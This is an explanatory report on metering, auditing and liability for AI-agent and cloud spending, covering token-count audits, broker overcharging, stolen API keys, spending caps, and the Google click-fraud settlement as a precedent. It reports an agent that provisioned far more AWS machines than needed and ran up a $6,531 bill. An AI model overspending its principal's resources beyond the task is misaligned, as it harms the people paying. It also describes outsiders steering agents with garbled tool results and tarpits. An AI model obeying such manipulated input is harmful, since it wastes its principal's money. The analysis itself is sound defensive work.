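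Microsoft's system, TokenOps, labels every model call with its run, agent and step and records the cost in a shared ledger. In one test, a search tool returned deliberately garbled results, and a research agent kept searching because it couldn't finish its task. The ledger can show how much the agent spent and at which steps, but it doesn't attribute that spending to the garbled results that prompted it. A person reading the log could work this out.

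As described, none of these standards or tools automatically links a model charge to the earlier tool return that added to it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, recommends recording, for each tool call, which later steps used its output. This would provide much of the information needed for the token count, but the comparison with normal behaviour would still require reruns.

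*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter system, TokenProv, in which signed records tie every charge to a model call that the user authorised. When a check fails, an auditor can narrow the fault to one or more of the user, the host, the broker and the provider, but not to the tool operator. Du and colleagues also note that a correct bill may still contain redundant calls. For example, if a search tool's poor results lead to ten unnecessary calls within the user's limits, the bill can pass every check.

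## Can the token count on the bill be checked?

Tracing extra cost to a tool starts from token counts that the model provider or a broker reports. If those counts are too high, a principal could blame a tool for tokens that no model processed.

### Why the principal can't simply recount

The principal can check the token count for some of the input. Its host assembled that text, so it can count the tokens with the provider's tokenizer and compare the result with the bill.

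The output is harder to check, because the same text can correspond to different numbers of tokens and only the provider knows which tokens the model generated. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus". A model might generate the word as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and a dishonest provider could report four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". At a fixed price per token, the provider would earn twice as much by reporting four.

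The paper proposes charging by the character instead of by the token. It proves that a provider loses the incentive to report splitting text into more tokens than it did only if the price depends on the number of characters. Customers could then check the charge for visible text by counting its characters, but they couldn't check the charge for hidden reasoning because they never receive that text.

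Hidden reasoning can make up most of the output on a bill. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows the usage record for one response from OpenAI's o4-mini, which lists 2,950 output tokens, including 2,624 of hidden reasoning. The customer could read only about 11 percent of the billed output. Providers have motives other than overcharging for hiding the reasoning. For example, competitors could use the full text to copy a model's behaviour.

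### What tests of brokers found

A broker is another party whose work the principal can't see. It reads each request before passing it on, so it can add text, choose a different model or change the reported usage.

Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten commercial brokers in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026). For GPT-4o, eight charged exactly what their reported usage and published prices implied. The other two charged 7.6 percent and 62.8 percent more.

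That comparison doesn't check the reported usage itself. One of the eight brokers whose bills matched reported about 365,000 output tokens, compared with about 201,000 from OpenAI's own service. The extra output may be real, for instance if the broker used a different model, but a matching bill doesn't show whether it is. Caching also differed, with almost half of the input counted as cached at OpenAI and none at seven of the ten brokers.

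Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, compared reported token counts by sending identical requests to the official services and to 20 brokers that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Five brokers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens per request than the official service did. Six of the 20 let customers read their account balance automatically, and at all six the charges matched the reported usage to the cent. One of these six was also among the five that reported extra tokens, so the customer paid for tokens that were unexplained.

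The invented firm makes 20 calls per task and pays $3 per million tokens, so a surplus of 4,200 tokens on every call would add about $0.25 to each task. A surplus of 60,000 would add $3.60, about twice as much as the search tool's update. If the firm had changed brokers in the same week as the update, it could easily blame the wrong company when comparing its bills from before and after.

Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the brokers had added text to the requests or only changed the count, and they don't accuse anyone of malice. Added text can be legitimate if the broker discloses it. The brokers weren't a random sample, so the results don't show how common such surpluses are. An ordinary customer can use the same method by sending the same request to a broker and to the official service and comparing the input counts. It works less well for output, because a model's answers to the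 same question can vary in length.

### Three ways to audit a provider's count

Researchers have proposed several audits for the parts of the count that customers can't check themselves. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the provider commit to its hidden reasoning without revealing all of it. The provider converts each token, and the block of text around it, into a numerical fingerprint that represents its meaning. It then combines the fingerprints in a hash tree, which has a single short code at the top that would change if any fingerprint changed.

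An independent auditor receives the top code, requests a random sample of the fingerprints and checks that they belong to the tree. This ties the provider to a fixed set of tokens, but some of them could be filler, so the auditor also uses small trained models to score how well the sampled tokens fit their block and how relevant the block is to the answer. In the researchers' own tests, CoIn detected up to 94.7 percent of inflated counts, but 40.1 percent when only 10 percent of the tokens were fake.

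Wang and colleagues developed PALACE, a system that predicts how many hidden tokens a response should have needed. The auditor trains a model on examples from the provider, each with a question, the full reasoning and the answer. The model then estimates the length of the reasoning from the question and answer alone, and the auditor flags a bill whose token count is far from the estimate.

In one test, 63.81 percent of PALACE's predictions were within 33 percent of the true length. For a response with 2,624 reasoning tokens, an estimate from about 1,758 to 3,490 would count as accurate. That range is too wide to settle a dispute over one response, though overestimates and underestimates may partly cancel out over many responses.

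The third method is a statistical test for text that the customer can see. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, use the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would normally use to write a given text. The auditor subtracts that estimate from the reported count and updates a running score, which starts at 1:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens))

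The constant λ sets how strongly each response affects the score. If the provider is honest, the differences average out to zero, and the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever passing 20. The auditor therefore flags the provider if the score passes 20.

For one small Llama model, the researchers set λ to 0.07. If a provider added three tokens to every response, the score would grow by about 21 percent per response and pass 20 after 16 responses, ignoring random variation. With one extra token per response, it would take about 45 responses. In simulations, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 responses. But the auditor needs the model's probabilities, so the model must be publicly available or the provider must open it to inspection.

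Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods in *Token Inflation* and found that each checks a stand-in for the number of tokens the model actually generated.

| Audit | What the auditor checks | What this doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | The hidden reasoning is relevant to the answer | The model generated that reasoning for this request |
| PALACE | The reported count is close to the predicted length | The model generated that number of tokens |
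| Statistical test | The counts are consistent over many responses | The count for each response is correct |

Hoque and colleagues conclude that these audits can discourage overcharging but can't guarantee a correct bill. In their tests, a dishonest provider could pass each audit with an inflated count, because the auditor depends on evidence from the provider. A stronger check would tie the count to the computation through protected hardware, a cryptographic proof or a third party that runs the model again.

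The result covers only three research systems, so it doesn't show that a reliable audit is impossible. It also isn't evidence that any commercial model provider has inflated its token counts, because the experiments used simulated providers and public collections of model output.

### Following each call from authorisation to bill

Even if the provider counts correctly, the broker can assemble a false bill from correct records. Du and colleagues designed TokenProv, a system of signed records that covers the whole path from the user's instruction to the final charge.

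Suppose the invented firm used TokenProv with a broker. Before the task starts, the firm signs an authorisation that lists the permitted providers and models, the pricing rules, and limits on tokens, retries and total spending. The host then gives each model call a new identifier. A retry gets its own identifier, linked to the previous attempt, so nobody can pass off two attempts as one.

When the host hands a call to the broker, both sign a record of the handoff. The broker and the provider also sign a record when the broker passes the call on, and this one fixes the model and the price list version before the model runs. Both sides keep a copy. After the call, the provider signs a receipt with the call's identifier, token usage and charge.

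At the end of the task, the broker and the host sign a settlement record and add it to a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. An audit can happen at random or when the firm challenges the bill. The auditor checks that every call the provider accepted, including those that failed, has exactly one receipt. The auditor then recalculates the bill from the usage and prices, adds any fees the firm agreed to, and compares the total with the broker's figure and with the bill the firm received. The total must also be within the signed budget.

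An auditor who matches calls to receipts one to one will catch a fraud that checking each receipt separately could miss. With the long search results, the firm's first call contains 2,000 input tokens and costs $0.006, while its twentieth contains 78,000 and costs $0.234. A dishonest broker could charge for the twentieth call twice and leave out the first. The bill would rise from $2.40 to about $2.63, but it would still have 20 entries that add up correctly, each with a genuine receipt from the provider.

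TokenProv's auditor would find two receipts for one identifier and none for another. The broker couldn't hide the missing call by deleting its own records, because the provider also has a signed copy of the handoff and can send it directly to the auditor.

### What TokenProv costs and what it relies on

Du and colleagues tested TokenProv with five fairly small open models, using requests that each made eight model calls. With TokenProv, the system handled 94.4 to 107.4 percent as many requests per second as without it. The figures above 100 percent most likely reflect variation between runs on shared machines. TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing during each request and more after it finished. With the smallest model, the total was about 152 milliseconds for a request that took about 19 seconds. The records used about 140 kilobytes per request, or roughly 1.4 gigabytes for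 10,000 requests.

These figures don't include the overhead of proving that the model really generated the tokens. TokenProv's design calls for protected hardware or cryptographic proofs for this, but the main speed tests used only receipts signed by the provider. In a separate test, the researchers generated proofs of the charge calculation and its link to the request, but not of the model's computation. Postponing these proofs until an audit reduced the delay for an eight-call request from 1.20 seconds to about 9 milliseconds. A full defence against invented reasoning would probably add more overhead.

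The researchers tested TokenProv's security with 1,600 attack queries, all with valid signatures. The attacks included altered totals, duplicate and missing receipts, and calls to models that the user hadn't authorised. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 and accepted all 100 honest bills. A basic system that only checked the signature on each record accepted the first attack in each of 100 series. A more advanced comparison system, with handoffs signed by both sides and exact matching, also rejected all 1,600. This suggests that those two features provided most of the protection, and that a simpler system than TokenProv could stop many billing frauds.

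The guarantee holds only if the user is honest and keeps the authorisation, the response and the bill. The ledger and the signatures have to be secure, and the user has to approve a method for verifying the provider's work. Someone also has to have kept evidence that contradicts the fraud.

Collusion can remove that evidence if the host takes part. When only the broker and the provider colluded in the tests, the host's signed handoff exposed them in all 500 trials. But the audit accepted all 500 bills when the host and the broker colluded to hide a call, and all 500 when the host, broker and provider together produced a consistent false record. A principal that runs its own host is therefore better protected than one whose host belongs to the company that sends the bill.

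When an audit fails, TokenProv reports a "responsibility interval", which is a range of parties in the order user, host, broker, provider. The range includes everyone who could have caused the fault, according to the surviving evidence. If the host signs two different records that each create the same call, the range includes only the host. In tests with a fault in the settlement record, which both the host and the broker sign, the range included both of them. If the evidence rules nobody out, the range includes all four parties.

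The range covers everyone between the first and last suspects, so it can include an innocent party. In the duplicate receipt example, the firm might learn that its bill was wrong but not whether the broker had acted alone. It would still know which companies to ask for an explanation, and that the provider was probably not one of them.

### What a correct count leaves open

A perfect meter would show that the provider did the billed work and that the principal had authorised it, but not that the work was useful. Hoque and colleagues explicitly leave out honest over-reasoning, in which a model really does generate more reasoning than a task needs, treating it as a question of efficiency rather than honest billing.

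A provider could also secretly make a model's answers longer and report the token count accurately. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, detect this by asking a service each question twice, once with an added prompt for a longer answer. The added prompt makes much less difference if the service is already lengthening its answers.

Seven of the 15 commercial services that Chen and colleagues tested behaved as if they were lengthening answers without disclosing it. In controlled tests on four open models, the method had a false-alarm rate below 2 percent. At that rate, fewer than one false alarm would be expected among 15 services, but the rate may not hold for commercial services. Chen and colleagues also count any undisclosed lengthening, whatever the provider's reason, so a flag isn't proof of dishonesty. A provider may have set up a model to give long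 answers because it believes customers prefer them.

The same limit applies to tools. The invented firm's bill of $2.40 is correct, because the model did read the longer search results. An audit can rule out the provider's meter and the broker's arithmetic as causes of the increase, but showing what the tool added requires comparing the run with a normal one.

A signed budget can let an auditor catch some of this extra cost. If the firm had authorised only $1 per task, the normal task would have stayed within the limit at $0.58, but the task with long results would have exceeded it on its thirteenth call. An auditor would then reject the $2.40 bill without deciding who caused the excess. But a host that enforced the limit would have stopped after twelve calls, and the firm would have paid $0.86 for an unfinished task.

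## Who has paid when cloud bills ran out of control?

Cloud companies rent out computing and storage and charge by use, so they had to deal with accurate but unwanted bills long before AI agents began spending money. By default, the account holder pays for any use that its passwords, keys and settings allowed.

### The default in the contracts

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", according to the June 2026 version of its standard customer agreement (AWS, 2026). The only exception is activity that AWS causes by breaching the agreement. The clause mentions a customer's "agents", which probably means people and companies, but it also covers what AI agents do because it applies to all activity under the account.

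Another clause treats customers as having done whatever they "permit, assist or facilitate" another person or company to do. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, the clause was still in the 14 August version. It could apply if the invented firm gave a tool operator access to its AWS account. Content from other companies can carry "separate fees and charges", and AWS gives no warranty for it.

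Customers must also pay "without setoff or counterclaim", so a firm that thinks AWS owes it compensation can't deduct the amount from its next invoice. AWS limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months, but this limit doesn't reduce the fees a customer owes.

According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), a three-person agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Thieves took its access keys and used $14,000 worth of Anthropic's Claude models in one day through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The standard terms set no upper limit on the agency's bill, but any damages it could claim from AWS would have been capped at about $180, a year of its normal payments.

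Google's terms are similar. Google (2026), a version filed with the UK government in January, makes the customer responsible for the security of its API keys, the codes that identify a customer's programs to a service, and "for any use of its Account". Google Cloud's terms of August 2020 left refunds to Google's discretion and barred claims about fees made more than 60 days after the invoice. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, and any law that forbids either company's terms overrides them.

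### Strangers' requests to one bucket

In 2024, the software engineer Maciej Pocwierz revealed that AWS had billed him for almost 100 million requests that he never made. InfoQ's *Amazon S3 Unauthorized Request Billing Issue* (2024) reports that he had created a bucket, a storage area on Amazon's S3 service, for a client's trial project. Willison's *30th April 2024* (2024) explains that Pocwierz accidentally gave the bucket a name that a widely used program used as a placeholder. Copies of that program then tried to store data in his bucket.

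S3 rejected the requests because the senders had no permission, but AWS still charged the bucket's owner the same rate as for successful requests. The Stack put the bill at $1,300 for one day and called the episode an accidental "denial of wallet" attack.

The term comes from cloud computing and is a play on "denial of service", an attack that floods a server with requests until it can't respond to anyone. A cloud service can often absorb such a flood by adding capacity. The victim then stays online but pays for the attacker's requests.

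Pocwierz could have avoided the charge only by choosing another bucket name, and he had no reason to do that. AWS could have stopped charging for rejected requests at any time, but it refunded him only as an exception. AWS also told customers on its help forum, in *Is there any charge for 403 requests over S3 bucket?*, that they could ask for a credit for unexpected charges of this kind.

AWS then made this favour a rule. Bucket owners no longer pay for a request that S3 rejects with an "access denied" error if it came from outside their account or organisation. AWS announced the change on 13 May 2024 and completed it by 19 August, according to its *Amazon S3 no longer charges for several HTTP error codes* (2024). In a news post, AWS (2024) traced the change to a customer's report. Customers no longer have to ask for this relief, and AWS bears the cost, not the developers whose program sends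 the requests.

### Stolen keys and AI models

A thief with a stolen key has a working credential, unlike the strangers who sent unauthorized requests to Pocwierz's bucket. The provider therefore carries out the thief's requests and charges the key's owner.

Rod Danan, who runs the interview-preparation company Prentus, paid Google less than $50 a month for years, mostly for maps. In March 2026, Google charged his card $10,138 within minutes, almost all of it for video and image generation that his company had never used. Johnson (2026) reported in The Register article *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* that Google had told customers to put their Maps keys on public web pages. Google later allowed the same keys to run its Gemini models.

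The thief caused this cost, but Google could have prevented it by blocking old Maps keys from accessing Gemini, and Danan might have prevented it by restricting his key. Google said most such thefts happen because customers leak their keys by accident. It initially refused Danan a refund, telling him it had found no evidence of fraud, but reimbursed him after The Register published his story.

Thieves stole the Gemini keys of Karin Gustafsson's Swedish company in April 2026 and ran up charges of more than 200,000 Swedish kronor, according to Gustafsson (2026), *Production project hijacked April 23, 200,000+ SEK fraud, 5 open support cases*. Google issued credit notes for about 191,000 kronor, but a credit note only cancels a charge on Google's books. The company had already paid about 47,800 kronor from its bank account, and by 1 July, more than two months after the theft, it had got none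 of that back. It was also disputing Google's decision to hold it to 25 percent of the acknowledged fraud under "shared security guidelines". Google had also suspended one of the company's live services and closed one of its billing accounts.

A small software company in Mexico that usually spent $180 a month on Gemini incurred $82,314 in charges in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. When Maruccia covered the case in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, the company said Google had not offered to reduce the bill. In *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026), a Polish taxi dispatch company writes that Google's safety staff flagged its project, yet a billing review found "no evidence of abuse".

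These are mostly the victims' own accounts. Customers who get a quick refund have little reason to write one, so the accounts don't show how often Google refuses, but they do suggest that publicity helps. The customer who wrote *$6,982.53 unauthorized Gemini API charges, 12 days into Billing/Finance review* asked for a "goodwill review" on Google's forum because attention from staff there had helped other people, including Danan. The request for goodwill suggests that the customer had no clear right to a refund.

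A provider can also promise relief in advance, and covered customers can then hold it to that promise. In June 2023, Google said it would reimburse customers for up to $1 million in costs from crypto-mining attacks, in which thieves use a victim's rented computers to generate digital currency (Weiss, 2023, *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*).

Customers have an even stronger claim to a refund when the provider makes the mistake, but payment can still be slow. In August 2025, a pricing error at Google billed Gemini customers for images they had never generated, and one customer reported more than $70,000 in charges. Google promised to refund all of the mistaken charges, according to PPC Land (2026), but its support staff offered some customers account credit instead of money. One developer was offered a $1,237 credit, which was of little use because he or she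 rarely used the service. Some customers were still reporting unresolved charges months later.

### An agent with its own cloud account

In May 2026, an agent ran up a large AWS bill with no theft involved. Its principal had given it access to an AWS account and asked it to index DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian, a participant in the network, recorded the episode in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

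The agent decided it needed five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus other services, according to InfoQ. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, duplicating everything. DN42 participants estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The principal noticed about a day later, when the charges reached a credit card, and shut the agent down. The bill was $6,531.30.

By the principal's account, AWS later reduced the bill by about $4,600, to $1,894. The standard agreement did not entitle the principal to this reduction, because the agent had used a valid key that the principal had supplied. The principal could have prevented the loss with a key that allowed only small machines. Waxell's *AI Agent Cost Controls* (2026) cautions that the story is based on Lan Tian's account and the principal's own statements. It is also unclear whether the principal had set up any spending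 alerts.

This is the only one of these disputes in which outsiders deliberately tried to steer an agent's spending. Lan Tian describes DN42 participants trying to waste the agent's AWS traffic and trap it in a "tarpit", a source of endless junk text. But the principal blamed the bill on the duplicated machines. If the junk text added to the cost, AWS billed the principal for it rather than the people who supplied it.

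### Why warnings arrive late

Cloud companies record a customer's activity before they record its cost. AWS logs the launch of a machine within minutes, according to InfoQ, but the cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in the billing data. AWS first has to collect usage from many services, apply prices and add the results to the account.

AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, according to the AWS documentation that Waxell quotes. If the DN42 agent spent its $6,531 evenly over 24 hours, it spent between $2,200 and $3,300 between updates. Google's data can also be slow. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner of a Brazilian tyre shop with a $14,000 bill reports that the charges took ten hours to appear.

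An alert only informs the customer, and the service keeps running until someone acts. A hard cap makes the provider refuse further use, but a cap that depends on billing data takes effect late because, as with alerts, the data is delayed. For example, AWS customers can automatically block new machines once spending passes a threshold, but this relies on the same delayed data and doesn't switch off machines that are already running.

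A limit on actions can work at once because it doesn't depend on cost data. If the DN42 agent's principal had banned large machines, AWS would have refused the agent's first attempt to rent one. The agent might then have rented many small machines, so the principal would also have needed a limit on their number.

An alert must also cover the charges that run out of control. In May 2026, an AWS customer received a $30,000 invoice for using Claude on Bedrock. According to The Register's *Bedrock and a hard place*, AWS's system for detecting unusual spending did not cover those charges because AWS billed them through its marketplace for other companies' products. AWS (2026) extended the system to Claude and other outside models on Bedrock on 19 August.

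### What caps providers now offer

Google offers customers two kinds of optional spending cap. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* introduced one for Gemini projects in March 2026, and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes one for a wider set of services. Google also sets limits for whole accounts, which *Billing* lists by tier.

| Google's cap | What it limits | Weakness |
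|---|---|---|
| Gemini project cap | One project's monthly spending on Gemini | Takes effect about 10 minutes late |
| Cloud spend cap | One project's monthly spending on one of four services | Takes effect late because of reporting delays |
| Account cap | An account's total Gemini spending: $250, $2,000, or from $20,000 to over $100,000, depending on the tier | Rises automatically as the customer pays more |

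Customers pay for whatever they spend during the delay. Google Cloud tells them, "You remain responsible for any overage costs accrued due to reporting latency." The thieves who used the Polish company's account spent $13,946 in 90 minutes, or about $155 a minute. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would cost the customer about $1,550 on top of the cap.

The account cap can also fail because Google can raise it without asking. One customer told Johnson that a $250 cap should have protected them, but the limit can rise to as much as $100,000 once an account is more than a month old and has spent $1,000 in total. Google kept this policy after it reimbursed Danan. A limit that rises with a customer's payment history may protect Google from unpaid bills, but it doesn't keep the customer within their intended budget.

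Providers can also remove caps. OpenAI dropped the hard caps on its pay-per-use service earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July, according to Torii, a software company that writes about spending controls. Torii also notes that each provider's cap covers only its own services. A firm that uses both Claude on AWS and Gemini on Google would need a cap with each company, and neither cap would limit the firm's total spending.

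In June 2026, the data company Databricks announced Unity AI Gateway, which sets spending limits across several model providers and can recommend cheaper models for simple tasks, according to Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls*. Databricks co-founder Patrick Wendell said some companies had gone from spending almost nothing on AI to running up monthly bills of tens of millions of dollars by accident. Databricks has a product to sell, and Axios doesn't report who paid those bills or whether anyone got a refund.

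A gateway can only limit the calls that pass through it. The DN42 agent spent its principal's money by renting machines directly from AWS, so a limit on model calls would not have applied to those charges.

### The objection to hard caps

A hard cap can shut down a service that people rely on. Suppose the invented firm runs 10,000 research tasks a month, which normally cost $5,760 in total, and caps spending at $10,000. After the search tool's update, each task costs $2.40, so the firm reaches the cap after about 4,170 tasks, less than halfway through the month. By then it has spent about $7,600 more than those tasks would normally cost. The cap prevents a $24,000 bill, but the agent stops with more than half of the month's tasks undone unless someone raises the limit.

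A cap also lets an attacker switch off a firm's agent by using up its budget, which turns a denial of wallet into a denial of service. If the cap applies to a whole account, the attack can also stop unrelated programs. InfoQ therefore recommends a separate cloud account for each agent's work. Zhang and colleagues tested limits inside the host, which are narrower still because they can end one session and leave the others running.

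Bad billing data could also trigger a shutdown. On 16 July 2026, an error in an AWS cost display showed some customers estimates in the billions or trillions of dollars. AWS didn't charge anyone these amounts, but some customers panicked and deleted working systems, causing their own outages, according to N2WS's *AWS's Billing Bug*. An automatic cap that used the same estimates could have shut down many more systems.

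These risks are a good reason to let customers choose between a spending alert and a spending cap. A shop may prefer an unexpectedly large bill to having its website shut off on its busiest day, while a hobbyist with an experimental agent would probably rather have the agent stop.

### An outsider's request and a tool's answer

The relief that AWS gives S3 customers is a weak precedent for a firm seeking similar relief from its model provider after a tool steered its agent, because the S3 rule depends on where a request starts. According to AWS's *Billing for Amazon S3 error responses*, the exemption for "access denied" errors applies when the request comes from outside the bucket owner's account or organisation. In the invented case, the firm's own agent called the search tool, and the firm's own host sent the long results to the model with the firm's key.

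The S3 rule wouldn't even help with S3 charges if the rejected requests came from the firm's own agent, because it covers only requests from strangers' accounts. Suppose a tool's response prompts an agent running in the firm's AWS account to save a file in one of the firm's buckets, which the agent has no permission to use. If the agent retries a million times, AWS can charge the firm for every rejection, or about $5 in total at the price Willison gives.

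The firm also received a service for its money, whereas Pocwierz got none because S3 rejected the requests to his bucket. The provider's model processed the long search results and produced an answer the firm could use. The provider had to spend computing power on the extra tokens, and it had no part in the tool's update.

The firm could reply that it asked for search results, not for five times as much text as usual, so it didn't want the extra tokens any more than Pocwierz wanted the strangers' requests. This complaint is reasonable but much harder for a provider to act on. AWS can check automatically which account sent a request, but a model provider would have to decide how long the results should have been and trust customers not to blame a tool for spending they had wanted.

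Danan and Gustafsson could tell Google that a stranger had used their keys. The firm is closer to the principal in the DN42 case, whose own agent spent the money with a key it was allowed to use. That principal got most of the bill cancelled, so the firm might get a reduction if it asked, but it couldn't insist on one. If the tool's operator tricked the agent into revealing its key and then used the key from another computer, the firm could instead point to requests that neither it nor its agent had made, though Gustafsson's experience suggests it might still wait months for its money.

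## How did online advertising deal with charges for fake clicks?

More than 20 years ago, advertisers faced a problem similar to the invented firm's. Search engines billed them for clicks that appeared in the logs but came from rivals, dishonest website owners or automated programs called bots, none of which was going to buy anything.

### Why paying per click invited fraud

Under pay-per-click advertising, an advertiser pays each time a visitor clicks on its advertisement. *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, Tuzhilin's 2006 assessment of Google's defences against invalid clicks, states that Google adopted this model in February 2002. Google had previously charged for every thousand times an advertisement appeared. Many advertisers preferred to pay for clicks because a click shows some interest, though it doesn't show that the visitor will buy.

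In March 2003, Google began placing advertisements on other people's websites and sharing the revenue with the owners, so both earned more when visitors clicked more. Advertisements on these partner sites brought in 40 percent of Google's revenue in the first nine months of 2006, according to its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2006). A site owner could cheat by clicking the advertisements, paying other people to click them or running a bot.

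Rivals instead clicked to use up a competitor's advertising budget. Tuzhilin describes an accounting firm willing to pay up to $10 a click and $100 a day to advertise next to searches for "tax return". At the full price, a competitor could use up the firm's daily budget with ten clicks. The firm's advertisement would then disappear, and the competitor's could move up the page and cost less per click. Tuzhilin considered greedy site owners the more serious problem for Google, and found that most invalid clicks came from small sites that had signed up online.

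Google and the advertiser each had only part of the evidence about whether a click was fake. Google could see clicks across its whole network, but only the advertiser could see everything a visitor did after arriving at its site. Google's reports gave only daily totals, so an advertiser couldn't tell whether Google had counted a particular click as valid. Google refused to disclose this because fraudsters could have used it to learn how its filters worked.

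### The Lane's Gifts settlement

In February 2005, the gift shop Lane's Gifts and Collectibles and another company, Caulfield Investigations, sued Google, Yahoo and other internet companies in Arkansas. Goldman (2005), in *Lane's Gift Click Fraud Complaint*, describes the three claims in an amended complaint: breach of contract, unjust enrichment (keeping money without a right to it) and civil conspiracy. For the contract claim, the plaintiffs alleged that the internet companies had agreed, at least implicitly, to charge only for clicks from "actual customers". Goldman, a law professor, thought a judge might want a clearer account of how the internet companies had broken that agreement.

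Google settled click fraud claims in 2006 for up to $90 million, without a ruling on what a "click" meant in its contracts. *Green Lights For Google's Click Fraud Settlement* (Boulton, 2006) reports that $60 million was for advertising credits and $30 million for legal fees. ClickZ's *Google's Click Settlement* adds that the credits could cover only half of an advertiser's Google bill. Advertisers who neither filed a claim by 4 August 2006 nor opted out would probably get nothing and lose the right to sue.

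According to the official notice quoted by ClickZ, each credit was based on what the advertiser had paid for "affected ads". If that amount was 1 percent of Google's advertising revenue since January 2002, the advertiser could receive 1 percent of the available credits. Advertisers themselves had to certify what percentage of their ads were affected by click fraud.

JURIST's *Judge approves $90M settlement in Google 'click fraud' lawsuit* (2006) reports a credit of $4.50 for every $1,000 of advertising. If that rate applied only to affected advertisements, as the notice suggests, an advertiser who spent $1,000 and certified that fraud affected 10 percent of it would have received 45 cents.

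Some advertisers received very little. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Advertisers Receiving Settlement Payouts* (2006) quotes an anonymous forum user who got $280 in credit after spending $480,000. At the full rate, the credit would have been $2,160. The difference would make sense if the user had claimed that fraud affected about 13 percent of the advertisements, but they didn't say what percentage they had certified.

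Brian Kabateck, a lawyer in a competing California case, complained that victims would get half a cent for each dollar of fraud under the settlement, according to Search Engine Watch's *Advertisers To Get Notices From Google In Click Fraud Settlement*. A court filing defending the settlement called a similar claim absurd. The filing, which Cutts quotes in *Independent report on invalid clicks released*, argued that $90 million could be 0.5 percent of the damages only if the damages were $18 billion, more than Google had ever earned.

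The two sides were measuring different things. Half a cent is close to what the notice's formula gives per dollar of affected advertising. At that rate, $60 million in credits would cover about $13.3 billion of advertising, so advertisers would have used all the credits only if they had claimed that fraud affected most of the advertising Google had ever sold. Kabateck also warned that Google might pay out much less than $60 million.

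The judge approved the settlement in July 2006 despite more than 70 objections. Several small companies argued that they couldn't afford to investigate their losses. Larger advertisers seem to have been more satisfied. Google said in a statement in Out-Law that 19 of the 20 biggest in the case accepted the terms. Another defendant, Ask.com, settled the same claims for less than $300,000, according to *Lane's Gifts and Collectibles, et al. v. Ask.com, et al*, a page by its lawyers at Fenwick.

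### Why nobody could define an invalid click

Before the judge approved the settlement, the two sides hired Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor of information systems at New York University, to assess whether Google's efforts against invalid clicks were reasonable. He visited the company three times, interviewed staff and examined internal documents.

Tuzhilin found that the usual definitions of an invalid click depended on the visitor's intent. A click that leads to a purchase is clearly valid, and a site owner's click on an advertisement on their own page is clearly invalid. But when someone clicks on an advertisement, leaves and returns for a second look they don't really need, software can't determine their intent.

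Even identifying an accidental double-click requires an arbitrary time limit. A second click a quarter of a second after the first gives the visitor no time to reconsider, so the advertiser gains nothing from it. If the second click comes ten seconds later, the visitor may be comparing prices. Tuzhilin asked whether the limit should be 0.5, 1 or 1.1 seconds, but the definition didn't specify one.

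Google therefore relied on practical tests. Some were fixed rules, such as one against double-clicks, and others flagged unusual behaviour, such as one person clicking 100 times a week on an advertisement that normally gets four clicks. Fraudsters could avoid these tests if Google published them, but advertisers couldn't check their bills if it kept them secret. Tuzhilin called this the "Fundamental Problem" of pay-per-click advertising. He suggested that advertisers could either trust the search engine or hire independent auditors, but considered both only partial solutions.

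Google checked clicks in stages. It first discarded its own test clicks and unreadable records, then ran automatic filters before billing. Slower programs later searched for patterns over longer periods, and staff investigated suspicious activity and complaints. If staff couldn't decide whether an advertiser's complaint was justified, Google credited the advertiser. When Google expelled a site owner, it credited advertisers for every click on that site over a certain period, including genuine ones.

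Tuzhilin concluded that Google's efforts were reasonable, but he couldn't say how many invalid clicks the filters missed. Google had no sample of clicks that it knew to be valid or invalid, so it couldn't calculate an error rate and had only indirect evidence. For example, only 2 to 3 percent of the invalid clicks caught by one new filter had escaped the older ones. This could mean that few invalid clicks remained, or that all the filters missed the same kinds. Tuzhilin acknowledged that the evidence would not satisfy him as a scientist.

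In *Google Click Fraud Report*, the law professor Goldman noted that both sides needed a favourable finding, because a harsh one might have derailed the settlement, though he didn't accuse Tuzhilin of bias. He also objected that Google had charged for the second click of a double-click until March 2005. Advertisers couldn't find these charges in their daily totals, so he argued that Google should search its own logs and refund the money without waiting for claims.

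Google soon began showing advertisers how many invalid clicks it had found each day, according to a news article that Cutts quotes. Google's current help page, *Invalid Clicks*, describes the figure as the number of clicks that filters removed. Advertisers can therefore see that the filters are working, but not which clicks the filters missed.

### Standards for traffic and sellers

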